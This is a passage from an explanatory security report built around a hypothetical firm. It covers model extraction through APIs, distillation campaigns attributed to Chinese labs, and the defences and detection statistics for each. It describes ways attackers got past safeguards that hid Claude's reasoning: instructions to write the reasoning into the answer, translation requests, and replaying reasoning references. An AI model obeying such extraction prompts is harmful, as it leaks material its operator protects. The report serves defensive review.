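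That might be barely enough for Wrenfield. If it took two weeks to choose a replacement for the vendor's model, four to test it and four to move customers across, it would finish with six days to spare. The vendor could also suspend Wrenfield's access without notice if it suspected misuse, for example because a thief used Wrenfield's key or a customer broke the vendor's rules through the assistant.

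Wrenfield can ask for a minimum notice period in its contract, and for a chance to answer an accusation before the vendor cuts it off. It should also find out whether a change of ownership would end the agreement. The vendor may refuse these terms, so Wrenfield needs a replacement that already works.

Wrenfield's own model is the obvious replacement for the vendor's model, but only if the servers can handle the extra traffic. Wrenfield can test that by switching off the vendor's model for an hour on a quiet day and measuring delays and errors. It should test the safeguards at the same time, because a filter tuned to the vendor's model may miss problems in another model's answers.

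## Recovering a model's parameters through its API

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or building a copy of its behaviour, from its answers. Any customer with access to the model can try it. Exact recovery gives an attacker every parameter, apart from differences that never affect an answer, so they can run the original model without paying for it. Partial recovery gives them some of the parameters, or a fact about the model such as its size. Imitation, usually by distillation (training another model on the answers), can produce a very useful copy, but its parameters may have nothing in common with the original's.

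### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Exact recovery is easiest with logistic regression, a model that turns a few numbers describing an input into one probability, such as the chance that a message is spam. For an input with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the model computes t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its parameters are the weights, w₁ and w₂, and the bias, b. Rearranging the formula gives

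ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The left side is called the log-odds, and anyone who sees p can calculate it. Each query therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown parameters. A model with d inputs has d weights and a bias, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose the weights are (2, −1) and the bias is 0.5. The attacker doesn't know this and sends three queries:

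| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b = 0.498 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b = 2.498 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b = −0.498 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The small errors come from the three-digit probabilities.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this attack on logistic regression models trained on public data, needing 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, using their own account on Amazon's prediction service, and then extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The equations for a small neural network with 2,225 parameters were not linear, so they searched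 for parameters that fitted the network's answers. With 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Rounding the probabilities makes the attack less precise but doesn't stop it. With two decimal places, the three queries above give weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. With one, they give 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41. The attacker can reduce the error by choosing inputs whose probabilities are near 50%, where rounding to two places changes the log-odds by only about 0.02, compared with up to 0.7 near 99%. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models with several classes, rounding to four or five places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

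If the model returns only a label, the three queries give "spam", "spam" and "not spam", which countless other models would also return. But the attacker can find where the label changes between (0, 0) and (0, 1) to within a thousandth, at (0, 0.5), using about ten queries. A similar search between (0, 0) and (−1, 0) finds (−0.25, 0). The line through those points is the boundary between the two labels, so the attacker can predict every label. They can't recover the parameters exactly, because weights of (4, −2) and a bias of 1 would give the same labels with different probabilities.

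Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries per model for this kind of search, 50 times as many as for solving the equations. Training a copy on well-chosen queries took only 827 to match over 99% of labels.

A review should therefore also cover the small models around a language model. If Wrenfield's input filter returned a score with each refusal, an attacker might be able to copy the filter and then use the copy to search privately for harmful text that the filter lets through. The attacker would also have to work out how the filter turns text into numbers. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to be easy but did not test it.

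### Why exact recovery hasn't scaled up

Researchers have extended exact recovery to deeper networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and some of these attacks use only the model's output labels. In 2025 one team presented a label-only attack whose workload should grow manageably with the network's size, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this isn't always true. A single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, because finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Even where the attack works, one step could take weeks of computation without further optimisation, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026).

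Language models are much harder targets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier extraction attacks change an input by tiny amounts, while a language model takes whole tokens. Language models also contain other kinds of units and layers, return less precise outputs, and are orders of magnitude larger than any previously extracted network. Carlini and colleagues therefore tried to recover only the last layer.

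### The last layer of a language model

A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. It gets the logits by multiplying its last layer, a fixed matrix, by the hidden vector, a list of numbers that changes with the prompt and is much shorter than the list of logits. The length of the hidden vector is the model's hidden width. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open-weight model, the hidden width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

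Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of its last layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its third score is always the sum of the other two. An attacker might see the scores (2, 1, 3) for one prompt and (1, 4, 5) for another. Every later response will be a linear combination of these two. The number of linearly independent responses, called the rank, is two here, so the attacker learns the hidden width.

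The attacker can also put the two responses side by side as the columns of a matrix. This matrix is the real last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, G, whose columns are the hidden vectors. The attacker has recovered W up to a linear transformation. They can't work out G from the scores, because a model with WG as its last layer and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would return the same scores.

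With a real model, rounding errors make every response look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, they estimated a width of 2,047 from this drop, compared with the true width of 2,048.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens at a time a bias large enough to push them into the top five, alongside the token that normally came first. They subtracted that token's log-probability and the bias from each of the four log-probabilities, which gave them four relative scores per query.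 They repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models as they stood in January 2024:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
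| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, and the researchers deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. However, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

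OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, and OpenAI has deprecated the three models whose widths the researchers published. The attack recovered only a small part of each model. In the LLaMA example, the last layer has about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers before it.

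### What current APIs still reveal

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that major providers have removed or restricted logit bias. The rules differ between models and settings. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that newer reasoning models in particular may support different parameters. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are not allowed with reasoning models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports still getting them from those two models with reasoning switched off. These are users' reports about older models, so a reviewer should test the exact version and settings in use.

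Attackers can still estimate parts of a model's design when its API doesn't offer logit bias. *Black-Box Inference* presents a method that does this for hidden width, number of layers and parameter count. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses only generated text to estimate a minimum parameter count. He tests how well a model continues famous works, such as classic novels and religious texts, because a model's size limits how much it can memorise. A competitor might want to know the parameter count, but it doesn't reveal the parameters' values.

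Where logit bias is still available, an attacker can use it to learn more than Carlini and colleagues recovered. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic an attacker can learn only the differences between scores. But computers store large numbers less finely than small ones. In a common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 16, so a tiny bias that changes a score of 15 can vanish when added to a score of 17. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) uses this rounding to recover the actual scores of two tokens in at most 52 queries. The attacker only has to see which token the model picks and know the range the scores lie in. In a separate experiment, also without probabilities, Chen and Gong recovered the last layer of a small model up to a linear transformation.

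An attacker can remove some of that ambiguity. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which forces the scores onto a high-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who works out the ellipse's shape learns much more about the layer. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) worked out the shape for a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model 64 times as wide (4,096) would take about 69 billion (64⁶) times as long. They consider the attack infeasible for production models.

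The most general result is a proof, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), that an efficient algorithm can learn a model from its scores if those scores, arranged in a matrix by prompt and response, have approximately low rank. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), the same researchers found that many modern models have this property. They could even generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. The algorithm would copy the model's behaviour but not its weights, and commercial APIs rarely return the full set of scores.

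None of this work comes close to recovering a whole frontier model.

### What each defence removes, and what it costs

**Withholding log-probabilities** forces an attacker to send more queries per score. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, an attacker with logit bias but no log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for an attacker with both. If the API offers neither, the attacker can still request the same continuation many times and count how often each token appears, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes. This is slow because estimating a 1% probability to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 9,900 samples, and the attack on the last layer would need millions of scores, many of them for tokens too rare ever to appear.

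Honest users lose a convenient measure of confidence when an API stops returning log probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini asks what else they could use to score the model's confidence.

An API can instead return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which protects a model's parameters much better than its abilities. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what the restriction hides in a small model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. The top 20 tokens held 82% of the probability on average, and an attacker couldn't tell how the other 18% was divided. But a copy they trained on the model's written answers gained 96% of the maths ability that the original had acquired through fine-tuning.

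**Restricting logit bias** is the better defence against last-layer recovery, because Carlini and colleagues' attacks all depend on logit bias. Partial restrictions may not be enough, since they also found a way to recover scores, less precisely, from an API that returned only the top log-probability and allowed only a bias of 0 or −1. Removing logit bias affects honest developers who use it to steer a model's wording or keep its answers to a fixed format. A list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses and still block the attack. For providers that have to keep logit bias, Chen and Gong show that subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias can, under certain conditions, hide the scores' actual size, though the differences between scores would still leak.

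Few honest users need an API's outputs to more than two decimal places, so rounding them does little harm. Rounding is worth doing for a small classifier, but an attacker can partly make up for it with more queries. Lower precision inside a language model seems to help even less. Carlini and colleagues stored a LLaMA model's weights with 8 bits and then 4 bits per number instead of 16, and found its hidden width just as easily.

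**Adding enough noise** to the scores could prevent last-layer recovery, but it may also make the answers worse. The noise has to be the same each time someone repeats a prompt. Otherwise an attacker could send each prompt 100 times and average the results, which would make the noise ten times smaller.

**Changing the architecture** can hide the low rank that the attack depends on. A developer could split the last layer in two and put a non-linear step between the parts, but the extra layer would be large enough to increase the computation needed for every answer. Adding fake dimensions to a finished model takes less computation. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024, with no material effect on its predictions. This hides the true width, but an attacker still recovers the real layer, mixed with the fake part.

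Customers of Wrenfield's document assistant don't need log-probabilities or logit bias, so the gateway should refuse requests that use either. A reviewer can check this by trying each with an ordinary customer's key. If Wrenfield wants confidence scores for its own use, it can read them behind the gateway.

Because the base is public, an attacker would learn little about Wrenfield's own model by recovering its last layer, unless Wrenfield had fine-tuned only that layer. The attacker could then run the public base to get the hidden vectors, which would remove the unknown matrix G, and solve for the new layer almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on a model with public lower layers and a private last layer.

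## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but a competitor could also use distillation to copy a model's abilities without obtaining its parameters.

### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a competitor wants to copy the skill with contracts that Wrenfield's model gained from fine-tuning. It would work roughly like this:

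1. Choose prompts that cover the skill, such as 50,000 questions about leases and invoices. They could come from real users, public tests or another model.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers. The competitor can also ask the teacher to grade answers that the student wrote.
3. Discard duplicates and answers that are clearly wrong.
4. Train the student. It learns to imitate the saved answers, or to write more answers like those that got good grades.
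5. Test the student on new questions.

The student learns to predict each token of the teacher's answers. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the loss from 1.61 to 0.51. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss over all the answers.

A simple measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

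(student's score after − score before) / (teacher's score − student's score before).

If the student improves from 40% to 64% and the teacher scores 70%, the student has closed 80% of the initial gap between them. Some of that gain might come from extra training on good text from any source. A fair test would therefore also train an identical student on the same amount of text from another source.

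The reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, usually teaches a student more than the answer does. If an employee asks when a tenancy can end, the answer may be a single date. The trace might show the model finding the notice clause, spotting an amendment that replaced it, and counting three months from the next rent day. A student trained only on the date would have to infer those steps. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives a similar reason for protecting traces, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that students gain more from teachers that reason.

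### Permission, breach and fraud

Wrenfield might want to distil a model itself by saving answers from the vendor's stronger model, which it already pays for, and training its own model on them. With the vendor's permission, this would be licensed distillation. If the vendor's terms forbid it, Wrenfield would be breaking a contract, even if it used its own name and paid its bills. Opening accounts with false identities or stolen cards would be fraud, whatever Wrenfield did with the answers.

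A reviewer should check the vendor's terms before engineers start saving the stronger model's answers as training data. If Wrenfield breaches those terms, it could lose access to the model.

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They mainly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

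These are Anthropic's own claims. It says it traced the traffic through network addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (details sent along with the text), and that industry partners had seen some of the same activity. It also says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it. Other signs are weaker, such as MiniMax moving nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which an honest customer might also do.

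The accounts averaged about 667 exchanges each (16,000,000 ÷ 24,000). Over 30 days, that would be about 22 a day, which a busy lawyer could reach. If the accounts shared the work evenly, a limit of 100 a day would have stopped none of it. To hold the whole campaign to a million exchanges, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 42 in total, and most paying customers would have left.

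Anthropic later reported larger campaigns. The Alibaba total in the first row of the table comes from a letter to two US senators, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The other figures are from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The last column gives the mean, which may hide large differences between accounts.

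| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Moonshot, one instance | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 282 |

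Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals can't be added together.

### Resellers and second-hand answers

The labs got much of their access from resellers, often called transfer stations, which work much like the services that sell stolen keys. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these resellers also open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

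A lab can also get Claude's answers without sending any requests itself, because some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. It also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations for training. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that model vendors can hardly stop this trade when the original conversations came from legitimate accounts.

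Copying a model this way can expose the private data of people whose conversations are used. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, then passed off Claude's answers as their own models'. The requests included company documents and working passwords.

### How strong the evidence is

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called a White House version of them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese ministries also denied them and accused US companies of distilling Chinese models, according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026). Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

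Other US developers have made similar claims. In a February letter, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter also described more elaborate methods, which combine generated data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. Google described an attack on its Gemini model with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. All three companies compete with the labs they accuse, but they are unlikely to have all invented the problem.

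Critics replied that AI companies had also trained on other people's work without permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This may make Anthropic less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened.

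The US government has sided with the developers. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy US models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI
published a joint advisory (2026) on the copying of US models by Chinese AI companies. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

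The advisory has at least one problem with dates. It says DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but it also lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Answers from GPT-5 could only have gone into later versions.

It is much less clear how far the campaigns explain Chinese progress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, stresses that nobody has independently verified the counts. It also compares the best US and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks, where the gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The campaigns continued while the gap was growing, so distillation can't be the only influence on it. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmarks can't distinguish these from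 gains made by copying.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no figures. Nie and colleagues showed that written answers can transfer most of a skill, but they used a small model and a single subject. None of this gives a reliable estimate of how much weaker Qwen or Kimi would be without Claude's answers.

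### Finding a campaign across accounts

Each request in a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Plenty of honest customers write prompts like that. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Investigators therefore compare accounts, looking for:

- the same payment card, network address or device details on accounts that are supposedly strangers
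- accounts that start, stop or change models together
- prompts built from one template with a few words changed
- many accounts that all practise the same narrow skill

A reviewer needs to know how much two accounts' active hours would overlap by chance. Two unrelated accounts that are each active in 20 randomly chosen hours of a 168-hour week will overlap in about 2.4 hours on average (20 × 20 ÷ 168). An overlap of 18 hours would be suspicious, but two employees in the same office could easily produce it.

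Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, such as nonstop use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once.

*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a simulated distillation account with a simulated heavy user:

| Signal | Distillation account | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | About 132 | About 125 |
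| Share sent through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Average gap between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Variation in that gap | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Variation in how predictable the prompts are | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Average safety score | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The timing and variety of requests distinguish the two accounts much better than volume or harmful content does. The researchers chose these values for a simulation, so a real attacker could behave differently, for example by adding random delays.

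Wrenfield's own traffic would look much more like the distillation account. Its software calls the vendor's API all day, puts the same system prompt in every request and asks almost entirely about documents. Switching between several keys is also weak evidence of distillation, because new-api, an open-source gateway cited in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), has a built-in mode for rotating keys.

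### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a vendor has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a campaign. A detector that catches 95% of the campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 950 campaign accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Only 8.7% of the flagged accounts (950 of 10,940) belong to the campaign, because honest accounts are so much more common.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag 999 honest accounts, and about half its alarms would be correct. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic claims a rate below 0.1% for its new safeguards, but does not specify whether that rate is per account or per request. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

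Adding a second test can help more than slightly improving the first. Suppose the vendor acts only if an account also fails a check for shared payment and network details, and this check has the same error rates as the first test. If the two tests err independently, they catch about 902 campaign accounts and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones, so about 90% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. In practice, the errors won't be fully independent. For example, fifty employees of one firm may share a card, an office network and a prompt template, and so fail both tests.

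### What to do about a flag

After a single weak flag, the vendor should ask for more evidence, such as proof of identity, or temporarily lower the account's limits. A ban makes sense once several independent signs link the account to a network. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so it can close the whole network rather than a few accounts. But waiting gives the campaign more time to collect answers. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now bans some accounts within two hours of the start of an operation.

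KultureGeek also reports that since September 24 Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. This makes repeated attempts expensive for attackers, but it also means that customers whose requests are wrongly flagged can be charged without getting an answer.

Wrenfield has an easier job with its own customers. If one firm among 2,000 were dishonest, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms, few enough for someone to phone every flagged firm.

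Comparing accounts requires logs of prompts, payments and network addresses, and these logs are a privacy risk. Anthropic's September report describes conversations relayed to Claude by Chinese labs that contained surveillance data, a company's internal strategy and working credentials for a Russian government database. The people who typed these messages probably did not know that Anthropic could read them.

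A vendor can reduce the risk of keeping logs by storing less data. It can use a secret key to convert card numbers into codes, so that it can still match accounts that share a card without storing the number in the log. It can also store a summary of each prompt's structure and keep the full text only for flagged accounts, for a fixed time, though this makes some campaigns harder to reconstruct. If the vendor agrees to store no prompts, its investigators will have to rely mostly on payments, timing and what they can detect as each request arrives.

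### Hiding the reasoning

Many vendors show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. This withholds the most useful training material from anyone trying to copy the model, but it also removes one way for customers to check how the model reached its answer.

Attackers have found ways to get a model's full reasoning trace. Alibaba added a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer. Another lab asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked to run a larger attack.

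Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to protect Claude's reasoning. Claude's API returned a reference instead of the reasoning trace, and Claude could use that reference to look up its earlier reasoning when the conversation continued. The labs saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

Anthropic has since restricted where these references work. New API accounts can't change the parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning. KultureGeek reports that older models can no longer read traces from recent ones, and that only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that these measures, together with new filters and faster bans, cut the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99%.

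That would be a large improvement, though Anthropic measured it on its own platform and nobody has audited the result. Even 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be about 1.5 million, ten times what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The attackers may also have moved to other vendors.

OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover reasoning from an earlier answer. The attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At 0.2%, an attacker would need about 500 attempts to recover each reasoning trace. However, this rate is an average, so a single technique could work much more often, and an attacker who found it would reuse it. The test also covered only the reasoning, and the answers themselves are still useful for training.

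### Spoiling the answers

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security lists options such as shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and correct information explained in different ways. The vendor could also route suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

Secretly giving worse answers is a bad response to a mere suspicion. With the first detector above, more than nine in ten of the affected accounts would be honest. If Wrenfield were among them, a property firm might get a worse answer about a notice period and never learn why. Attackers would be better able to notice, because they have sophisticated ways to test answers for such countermeasures, according to the advisory. Refusing the request openly would be fairer.

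*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for any single customer. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so 50 accounts that ask the same question normally get a variety of answers. The method links these random choices across accounts. Suppose a model would solve a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by a diagram 40% of the time. In an extreme version of the method, each account would still have a 60% chance of getting algebra, but all 50 would get the same solution, so the other 49 accounts would add almost nothing to the training data.

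The researchers tested the idea on mathematics, programming and images, and in one image test they spread the requests over 50 accounts. It probably works best against attackers who collect many answers to similar questions. An attacker with millions of different questions would lose less, because fewer of them would be duplicates. The vendor must also recognise similar questions from different accounts, which brings back some of the privacy problem.

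### Proving afterwards that someone copied a model

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours tokens from one of them. A student model trained on enough of this text may learn the same preference.

Suppose ordinary text takes 50% of its tokens from the favoured half and a suspect model's text takes 52%. If the tokens are independent, the share in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the suspect's share is four standard deviations above the average. Ordinary text would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

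The pattern wouldn't prove fraud, because the student might have learned it from web pages where honest customers had published the teacher's answers. The vendor could use a separate key for a suspected network of accounts, which would link the student more closely to them. An attacker could weaken the pattern by having another model paraphrase the answers before training.

A fingerprint is a distinctive habit of a model, such as an unusual way of answering certain questions, that may carry over to a student model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* looks for signs of distillation using only the suspect model's behaviour, so its approach would suit models that outsiders can reach only through an API.

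Another test checks whether the suspect model assigns unusually high probability to the teacher's answers. In *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, researchers trained a set of comparison models to learn what results to expect. Their test identified every distilled model and raised no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but a small trial can't rule out rare mistakes. If a test cleared 30 out of 30 innocent models, its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

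The test also assumes that the investigator has a set of answers that the suspect model was trained on, and that the suspect model was trained with the same procedure as the comparison models. A competitor is unlikely to reveal either. The comparison models could be expensive to train if the suspect model is very large.

Even perfect proof of copying can't remove the skill from the student model, especially once its developer has published the weights. Proof can support a lawsuit or a ban, but Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three labs when it accused them in February. Wrenfield is better placed to use it because it knows who its customers are and has a contract with each one. Those contracts should forbid training on its model's answers, and Wrenfield should keep the records it would need to show a breach.

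## Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

An adversarial input is crafted to make a model either make a mistake or help with something it should refuse, whereas someone copying a model wants it to answer normally. The mistakes are easiest to understand in a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that a classifier labels differently from the ordinary input x, even though the change δ is so small that it shouldn't matter. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes people could hardly see made neural networks mislabel pictures.

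The small spam model from the section on recovering parameters computes t = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and labels a message spam if t is above zero. For the input (0.2, 0.6), t is 0.3. Someone who knows the weights can lower x₁ by 0.11 and raise x₂ by 0.11, which brings t down to −0.03, so the model no longer labels the message spam. With images, much smaller changes can add up to a larger effect, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each had a weight of 0.01, changing every number by 0.001 in the right direction would move t by about 1.5.

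Suppose Wrenfield adds a classifier that labels scanned invoices as genuine or altered. A forger with full knowledge of the classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the "genuine" score, adjust the scan slightly in the direction that raises the score most, and repeat. A forger who can only send queries has to estimate those effects from the answers. That's much easier if the classifier returns probabilities, because they show whether a change helped even when the label stays the same.

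A forger can also develop an attack on a similar model and query Wrenfield's classifier only once the attack is ready. Szegedy and colleagues found that an image change designed to fool one network could also fool another trained on different images. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks also transfer between networks with different architectures. They don't always transfer, but keeping the weights secret is not enough to prevent them, especially for a company that builds on a public model.

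### Training on the attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats as a minimisation problem with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and ε for the largest change allowed. For each training picture, the developer searches for the permitted change that causes the greatest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. The worst change depends on the weights, so the developer has to repeat the search each time the weights are updated. If each search takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

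Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The last column below includes only the models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture.

| Test pictures and largest change | Mean accuracy, ordinary pictures | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy lost to adversarial training |
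|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8 of 255 brightness levels per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 levels per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
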